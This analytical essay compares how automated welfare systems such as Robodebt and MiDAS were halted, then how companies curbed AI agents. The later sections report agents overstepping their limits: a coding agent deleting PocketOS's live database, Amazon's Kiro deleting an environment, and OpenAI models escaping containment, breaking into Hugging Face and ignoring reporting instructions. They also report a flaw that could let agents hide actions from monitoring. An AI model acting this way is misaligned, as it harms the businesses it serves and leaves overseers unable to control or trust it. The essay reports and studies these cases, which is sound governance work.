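Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year. For a full year, it divided the annual earnings by 26 (Whiteford, 2021, *Debt by design*).

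Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The year's income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual | After averaging |
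|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,850 |

The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the false debt to A$6,435. Averaging also halves the person's calculated income in the 13 working fortnights, but this doesn't reduce the debt if the person claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

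Under this simple rule, averaging does no harm to some people. Someone who stays on benefit and earns A$300 in one fortnight and A$700 in the next loses A$400 of benefit in total, whether the calculation uses actual or average earnings. Averaging goes wrong when earnings drop to nothing or rise high enough to end the benefit, which is common among people moving in and out of work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes an analysis in which more than 80% of people had fortnights when their income differed from their average by over A$200.

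Errors in real cases could be just as large. The department claimed just over A$3,200, plus a penalty, from Deanna Amato, a former student. She found out when it took her tax refund of about A$1,700. After she sued, the department asked her employers for their records and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

Before Robodebt, officials had used a mismatch in someone's income records only as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and, where necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week and could raise a debt without an official checking the case. It relied heavily on people replying, but in the 2015 pilots only about 40% had made contact. Some had moved house since leaving benefits. Others replied only to confirm that the annual figure was right, not knowing that the system would then average it.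 The department had left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

### Five years of warnings

Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to develop the plan and the legal changes it required. By March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services as they prepared the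 proposal.

Complaints about false debts filled the Australian media in December 2016 and January 2017. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview chapter in full.) The department instead improved the letters and the website and renamed the programme twice, but left averaging in place.

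An official review then made the scheme harder to stop. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and asked about the legal basis. Social Services produced new advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for older advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In the April 2017 report, the Ombudsman raised no doubts about whether averaging was lawful, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

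Individual appeals also did little to stop income averaging. Between April and September 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled five times that the agency could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The department corrected those cases but did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department could lose repeatedly and still average everyone else's income. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the draft finalised.

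Victoria Legal Aid, a state-funded legal service, filed its first case over these debts in February 2019, for a client named Masterton. Within a week the department cut her debt from over A$3,700 to about A$600, and it later accepted that she owed nothing, so the court had nothing left to decide. In the later case, for Amato, the department again dropped the debt but refused to pay her interest, so the court still had a dispute to decide.

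The Masterton case had also led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for his opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. The Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful on 27 November, after the government conceded the case.

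The court ruling came eight days after the policy changed, so it could not have triggered the change. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the government confirmed it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the challenges. Without the lawsuits, the department would probably not have asked the legal question it had avoided for five years.

The announcement only narrowed the system's authority, because the agency could still compare tax and benefit records and raise debts if it had other evidence. The government called the change a refinement in its budget update that December.

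### Why officials kept going

The government kept Robodebt running mainly because of the money it was expected to save. The 2015 budget forecast that the wider package would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. A larger package in November 2016, just before the public outcry, was expected to save a net A$3.7 billion. Once the government had budgeted for these savings, stopping the scheme would have left a gap to fill. Whiteford points out that the surplus forecast for 2019–20 was only A$5 billion.

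The expected savings were unrealistic from the start. Officials had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies in each year, and those reviews had probably produced most of the recoverable money. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

Ministers presented the scheme as protection against people cheating the welfare system, though the Royal Commission heard evidence that there was very little fraud. Officials had a better argument, which was that the agency needed a last resort when people didn't reply, because otherwise those who really were overpaid could keep the money by ignoring its letters. But the department could have asked employers, as it had done before 2015 and as it did when it found that Amato owed A$1.48. It had dropped this check because the savings depended on keeping staff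 out of the process.

### MiDAS and fraud without intent

Michigan's unemployment agency also treated a failure to respond as evidence, but it went further and accused people of fraud. Its computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS followed fixed decision rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

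MiDAS flagged a possible problem in a claim and sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. People had ten days to respond. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), certain answers, or no reply, led to a finding of fraud. The system could then send the notice and start collecting the money, for example by taking wages. The penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many of the accused no longer received benefits or checked their accounts, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that some never got a questionnaire.

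The state later reviewed its own decisions, with these results:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, full review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, with staff involved (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from the first row, which is based on Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The other two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the second review includes all the cases in the first, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer decisions. The 85% is therefore a better estimate for the whole system than the 93%, which covers only the cases the state reviewed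 first.

The agency said that in most reversals the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so neither percentage is the share of people who owed nothing. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not reliably establish intent from a wage record and an unanswered questionnaire.

The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence of how much human review helps, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and investigators may have received the ones with clearer evidence. The 44% is more informative by itself, since it means that thousands of false accusations remained even when staff were involved.

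The agency's explanation for many of these errors closely resembles what went wrong in Robodebt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had so far reversed 6,872 cases in which staff had played a part. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks on benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Requiring staff to approve each decision would not have prevented these errors if the staff followed the same rule.

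### What Michigan took away in 2015

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. According to a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), trained staff had to investigate and decide every case from then on, and contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The state legislature wrote the changes into law in December 2016.

The reason for the change is less clear than in Australia. Claimants and a labour union had filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and federal officials were looking at the agency's practices, but the agency has publicly given the date of the change without explaining it. The agency also had a financial reason to keep using MiDAS. A state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the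 budget. People whom MiDAS had falsely accused were adding to the fund, though its growth doesn't prove that anyone kept the system running for the money.

This narrowed MiDAS's role, but the software stayed in use for more than a decade afterwards. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022) announced a replacement while the state was still running its unemployment system on MiDAS. Michigan Chamber's *Michigan unemployment system replacement coming Feb. 23, what employers need to know* (2026) describes a first phase that covers only employers' taxes, with benefits to follow.

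MiDAS may have regained some authority during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports on a state audit of 2.1 million fraud investigations recorded between January 2020 and December 2022. The agency had closed 72.7% of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS. If the rules mainly cleared people, this was very different from letting the software accuse them. The audit also found that about 800,000 cases were still open, and that the agency had not made the related payments in nearly 80% of them. A claimant waiting for a person to review the file could be as short of money as one the software had wrongly accused.

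### Two separate Dutch cases

Accounts of Dutch welfare automation often merge SyRI with the childcare benefits scandal. They involved different agencies and ended in different ways.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. Redden and colleagues date it from 2014 to 2020. It let public bodies combine records such as tax, benefits, housing and debts for people in a chosen area, and it listed those who might be committing fraud. Officials then decided whom to investigate. SyRI had no decision authority, since it could not stop a payment or demand money.

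On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. The government did not appeal.

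The ruling still allowed similar systems with better safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that lets several partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse personal data. Critics call it "Super SyRI". Its methods resemble SyRI's, but its main targets are organised and financial crime.

In the childcare scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. It often reclaimed the full amount over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for staff to check, and for part of that time the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

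The model made some families much more likely to face an investigation, but the ruinous demands came from how officials and courts interpreted the law. Choosing families at random would have spread the harm more evenly without making any demand smaller. Withdrawing the software would therefore have addressed the discrimination but not the rule that left people in debt.

In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. The SyRI ruling did not resolve the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

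### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American cases involved Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which also pays for care at home for many disabled people. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm called RUGs to set how many hours of home care people received. Nurses had previously decided this using their own judgement, and state officials said the algorithm would make the decisions more objective and consistent.

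Consistency is a benefit if two nurses would give the same person very different amounts of care, but it also means one mistake affects everyone with the same condition. During the legal dispute, lawyers discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours of care. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody in the state could explain one person's cut when they asked for the old assessments back.

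An Arkansas state court struck down the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The ruling did not forbid algorithms in general, and Arkansas introduced a different assessment in 2019. A ruling on procedural grounds can stop a system quickly, but the agency can then replace it fairly easily. Robodebt's legal problem was much harder to fix, because the government would have had to change the rules under which people had received their benefits years earlier.

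In Idaho, a formula set annual care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When the budgets fell sharply, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in January 2012. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Experts who later examined it found that the state had built it on badly flawed records and discarded much of the data. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the right to due process.

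The Idaho case reportedly took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert costs. At an assumed $250 an hour, the lawyers' time would be worth $500,000. Hardly anyone whose care budget had just been cut could have paid that, so the challenge depended on a charity willing to bring a single case for thousands of people.

### How long each system lasted

| System | Start | First documented warning | Trigger | Halt | Warning to halt |
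|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Internal legal advice, November 2014 | Solicitor-General's advice during a lawsuit | November 2019 | 5 years |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | October 2013 | Lawsuit, April 2015 | Unclear | August 2015 | 4 months |
| SyRI | 2014 | Official advice on the draft rules, 2014 | Court ruling | February 2020 | About 6 years |
| Dutch childcare risk model | 2013 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Political and press pressure | 2020 | About 3 years |
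| Arkansas care algorithm | January 2016 | Complaints, 2016 | Court ruling | May 2018 | About 2 years |
| Idaho care formula | 2011 | Lawsuit, January 2012 | Court ruling | March 2016 | About 4 years |

The last column does not fairly rank how slowly officials reacted. The Australian government had to give the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, and a search that large is likely to turn up early warnings. No public inquiry of comparable size examined MiDAS, so somebody at the agency may well have objected long before April 2015 without the objection becoming public. The time from start to halt, which depends less on what investigators found, was 22 months for MiDAS, 28 for Arkansas and 52 for Robodebt.

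Lawsuits usually led to a halt within two years, sooner than the table might suggest. The halt came four months after the first important lawsuit for MiDAS, nine months for Robodebt, about 16 for Arkansas and 23 for SyRI. Idaho took over four years, although court orders protected many people's budgets in the meantime. In Australia, most of the delay came before anyone brought a suitable case. More than two years passed between the national outcry and the Masterton lawsuit.

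Australia recovered an average of about A$2,000 per person, a serious loss for someone on benefits but far less than the cost of a court case, so many people paid. In Michigan, claimants appealed only 4,955 fraud penalties and left 62,784 unchallenged, an appeal rate of about 7%. An agency that judges its system by the number of successful appeals will therefore see only a small fraction of its errors. Agencies can also delay a general ruling for a long time by settling each strong case, as Australia's did.

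### Who paid, and who got their money back

In all these cases, the people affected bore the losses first. Australia recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people before the halt. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it would lose a class action, the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. The refunds did not compensate anyone for lost sleep, illness or missed rent. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, or less than A$300 each if divided equally among everyone who had paid.

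The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents showing how much officials had known. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million. Compensation makes up A$475 million of this, and a company that helped fund the case receives A$35 million of that sum.

About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). If all of them qualified and the fund paid out in full, they would receive an average of roughly A$3,500 each. Most people who had money taken can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss, or apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Where a false debt contributed to someone's death, their partner and close relatives can also claim if they became ill as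 a result. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individual payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the halt.

The scheme's extra cost to the government was roughly the A$660.5 million in two settlements, plus whatever it spent on running the scheme, recalculating debts and holding the inquiry. The New Daily puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the settlements and all the false debts (A$1.763 billion). But more than half of those debts were never paid, and cancelling them cost the government only savings it should not have expected. The A$751 million it refunded was money it had taken from people who did not owe it.

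Michigan finished its review two years after the halt and refunded more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action over the false accusations. The Dutch government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, a much larger sum per person, which reflects how many had lost jobs, homes or savings.

Arkansas paid $460,000 in a later federal settlement. That case appears to concern people who lost care when the state changed its assessment in 2019, after it had dropped the RUGs algorithm. If so, the payment did not compensate people for the hours they lost under RUGs. Lost hours of care are also harder to restore than money, because a person who spent a year without enough help to get out of bed can't use the missing hours later.

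### Sweden and Australia since 2025

When parents claimed benefits for caring for a sick child, Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine learning system to choose which claims its staff should investigate. In November 2024, journalists reported that the system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people with low incomes. The agency stopped using it in 2025, while the Swedish data protection authority was examining it. As with SyRI, the system had only advised staff, who carried out the investigations.

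Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework tracks whether unemployed people attend appointments and look for work, and it can suspend, reduce or cancel their payments. A law that took effect in April 2022 required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. The government did not build that step into the system, which went on cancelling payments until July 2024. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system had unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people.

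The government paused the harshest penalties, starting with cancellations in 2024 and payment reductions as well in 2025. It kept automatic suspensions, the most common penalty, so people could still temporarily lose their income without an official deciding.

These cancellations continued throughout the hearings of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, which began in 2022 and also concerned a welfare system that did not follow the law. The commission's final report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit the systems. An auditor comparing the compliance system's rules with the 2022 law could have found the missing step before anyone lost a payment.

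## AI agents in companies and laboratories: failures and the limits that followed

A company that runs an AI agent can stop it within hours because it controls the software and needs no outside permission. Welfare agencies, by contrast, took between four months and about six years to act on the first documented warning. The company also decides how much authority to remove and when to restore it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, then resumed without live internet access. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia brought back staff but announced no new limits on their AI.

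### Rehired staff, unchanged systems

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later, it said the assistant handled two-thirds of its customer chats, including refunds, returns and cancellations, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

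Klarna kept using the assistant, and said in November 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 human agents, more than before the recruitment began. Easier access to staff may have moved some conversations away from the assistant, but Klarna announced no limit on what it could do in the rest, so there is no documented rollback after this failure.

Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and dropped the cuts, but announced no change to what the bot could do. The bank had overestimated how much work the bot would save, though the bot may have handled its own calls well.

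Staff numbers are a poor measure of an automated system's authority. A company can hire a hundred people to meet growing demand without changing what its bot is allowed to do, or stop the bot from issuing refunds without hiring anyone. The share of refunds that the bot issues without approval would be a better measure, but neither company has published such a figure.

Meta's experience is even harder to count as a rollback. TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans*, an opinion article from August 2026, repeats a report that Meta once planned to replace 60% of its workforce with AI. The article also describes the plan as an attempt to "transform" that part of the workforce, which could mean keeping most of the people. Either way, a failed staffing plan takes authority from an AI system only if the system was already doing the work, so this is not evidence of a rollback.

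### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing.

The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used another credential, found in an unrelated file, that allowed any operation on the account. Railway's system did not require confirmation. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says that the volume held the live database and its backups, and that the whole incident took nine seconds.

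Nobody had meant to let the agent delete live data. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and PocketOS had not realised that the credential gave such wide access. The agent could do whatever the credential allowed, regardless of its instructions. A company that keeps a list of its agents' official powers could therefore be badly wrong about what they can do.

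The reason for the agent's choice is less certain. Crane titled his account *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, but a model's explanation of an earlier action is also generated text and can be wrong. The Verge advises readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot.

PocketOS staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and email logs until Railway recovered the data from off-site backups. Railway's chief executive said that its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, had behaved as designed, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*. Railway still changed the design, adding a 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final and a way to undo it immediately, according to Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*.

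This slightly narrowed agents' authority. An agent can still order a deletion without anyone's approval, but it can no longer make the deletion permanent immediately. That brings it closer to the highest level on Zhao and colleagues' scale, where a system acts alone but only in reversible ways. The delay would not help if an agent overwrote records instead of deleting them, or if it deleted a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody noticed until Monday.

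Railway made this change. PocketOS has no documented rollback of its own, though it may well have replaced the credential. The Verge's note ends with the remark that "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning that people have gone back to letting AI write software with little checking, but this is partly a joke and so is weak evidence of what PocketOS's agents can now do. A researcher who recorded only the owner's response would find no rollback in this case and would miss Railway's restriction, which also applied to its other customers.

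### Did Amazon require senior approval?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week. During the longest, which lasted about six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

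heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* describe the same rule. Their agreement adds little, because the coverage goes back to the Financial Times and the same internal documents. The rule is still fairly credible, since it comes from a document and not from an anonymous employee's memory.

According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not that incident's root cause. A review rule could make sense even if Amazon is right, because an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool can also break a website.

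It is less clear whether the rule took authority from AI, because that depends on whether junior engineers had been properly reading each change before releasing it. If they had, the AI was only giving advice, and the rule took authority from the engineers. If they hadn't, the AI was in practice making the decisions, and the rule narrowed its authority.

An incident in December 2025 is more clear-cut because the agent acted alone. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a tool that cloud customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the tool's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. Amazon called the December outages "extremely limited" and has tended to describe such incidents as problems with access permissions, PC Gamer reports. Amazon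 introduced the approval rule about three months later, after the much more visible outages on its shopping website.

The rule could also become a formality. If ten junior engineers each release five AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take 12.5 hours a day. A senior engineer with two hours a day for reviewing would have less than two and a half minutes for each change. Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, which probably left fewer people to review changes.

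Amazon kept its AI coding tools. It is unknown whether the approval rule still applies. The public learned of the rule through a leak, so Amazon could drop it without anyone outside the company noticing.

### OpenAI's withdrawals before September

OpenAI withdrew authority from its own models several times in 2026. The first documented case involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some staff were using internally. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, it published its results on a public website after OpenAI had told it to report them only on an internal channel.

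OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company paused access to the model, turned its failures into new tests, and trained it to remember instructions for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. The company then gave staff limited access again. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. Because these cases came from known failures, the test gives little idea of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

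A much more serious failure came to light in early July. During an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), the breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible. Agents from the same pool had already caused two incidents that spring, though OpenAI may not have known about them.

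OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's account of what it did next. It immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

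On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. It kept many Astra tasks on hold but let others continue under its strictest controls. Nobody outside the company ordered these limits. OpenAI had a written policy to "halt further development" of a model that reached a critical level of risk until it had specified adequate safeguards, which Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes as a voluntary commitment.

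This did not necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI had only found that Astra might have reached the critical level. But the company had written the rule, was judging whether it applied, and was already rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Boeing, by contrast, could not return MCAS to service until the FAA agreed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

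### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically but did not, and about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

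OpenAI had announced stricter procedures a month earlier. Staff had to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes of an alert that it was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If that rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the suspension lasted until 1 October, and OpenAI used that time to add two independent layers of protection against the same kind of failure. The company also had teams of its own agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting.

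Most of OpenAI's research resumed after the 11-day suspension, but TechSpot reports that the company decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped giving its frontier models (its most advanced ones) internet access during training. That restriction still applied in November.

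That narrowing covers only the research stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Once employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. At that stage the company relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and on the model behaving as intended.

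OpenAI also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, so a shutdown is less likely to fail as one did in September. If the employee who acknowledged that alert had been able to use the control at once, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

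Outside evidence on the repairs is limited. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

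### What going back costs

The companies and suppliers that set new limits differed in how quickly they acted and how much of the damage they could undo.

| Case | Time from failure to response | Reversing the damage | Cost of the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Stopped only after the deletion; date of Railway's change not published | Railway restored the data, but customers had already lost working time | Deletions take 48 hours to become final |
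| Amazon | About three months after the Kiro incident | Services came back within hours | Senior engineers' time |
| OpenAI, July | Three days before it recognised the breach, then immediate | It could not undo the intrusion | Weeks of delayed research |
| OpenAI, September | Nearly three hours to stop the run | It could not recall what the model had sent | 11 days of paused work, then training without the internet |

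Stopping an agent quickly does not always help. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a 35-second halt would have come too late. Fast shutdowns are most useful against failures that build up over minutes or hours, as in September. To guard against a single destructive command, a company needs a limit already in place, such as a credential that cannot delete anything or a delay like Railway's.

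Returning work to people gets more expensive the longer a company waits. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts about a month after announcing them, when it could still offer employees their old jobs. Klarna had to recruit when it changed course, more than a year after its assistant took over most chats. Amazon still had senior engineers who could review code, but each review took time from their other work.

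OpenAI had no earlier human process to return to, because people can't do a model's training for it. Withdrawing authority instead meant delay and extra computing. In August it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. That extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI monitors the models, whereas a pause causes no further delay once it ends. But the models and their training environments remain after a pause, so OpenAI can restore authority almost as easily as it withdrew it. A company that has to hire and train staff to take over from an agent has more reason to keep them.

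### Are agents governable if companies can pause them?

OpenAI argues that no set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely and be ready to pause or roll back. Its own record gives this view some support, because it withdrew authority from its models three times in a few months without a court order, and each time it put them back into use with more safeguards. By contrast, Australia's government took five years to stop Robodebt, even though it had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme started.

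That record covers only failures that OpenAI noticed. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June, but that the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. A company can respond quickly to every alert and still govern its agents badly if many failures never set one off. Measuring response time from the failure rather than the alert would be a better test, but OpenAI would first have to find the failures it missed.

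Critics can also point out that the pauses were short and delegation kept growing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September pause was the second in three months. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping." OpenAI's November document says research needs tighter controls than ordinary use, and cites as an example a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on a single mathematical problem.

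Figures on the wider trend are less conclusive. Bolling reports that agents accounted for 64% of the tokens (small units of text) that OpenAI's business customers generated with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. But the figure dates from June, before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show how customers reacted to the later pauses. It also overstates how much customers delegate, because an agent may generate thousands of tokens on a task that a chatbot would answer briefly. Sinch found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back an agent, but this doesn't show whether they use fewer agents overall, since a company can withdraw one and launch several more in the same month.

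The two views are compatible, and the OpenAI case fits both. The company's pauses changed the conditions its models worked under, and the ban on internet access in training was a real loss of authority. Neither noticeably reduced how much work the company gave to agents. Better evidence would come from companies that recorded, before and after a failure, the total number of actions their agents took and the share that went ahead without approval. A falling share would show that a company had become more cautious, even if the total kept rising.

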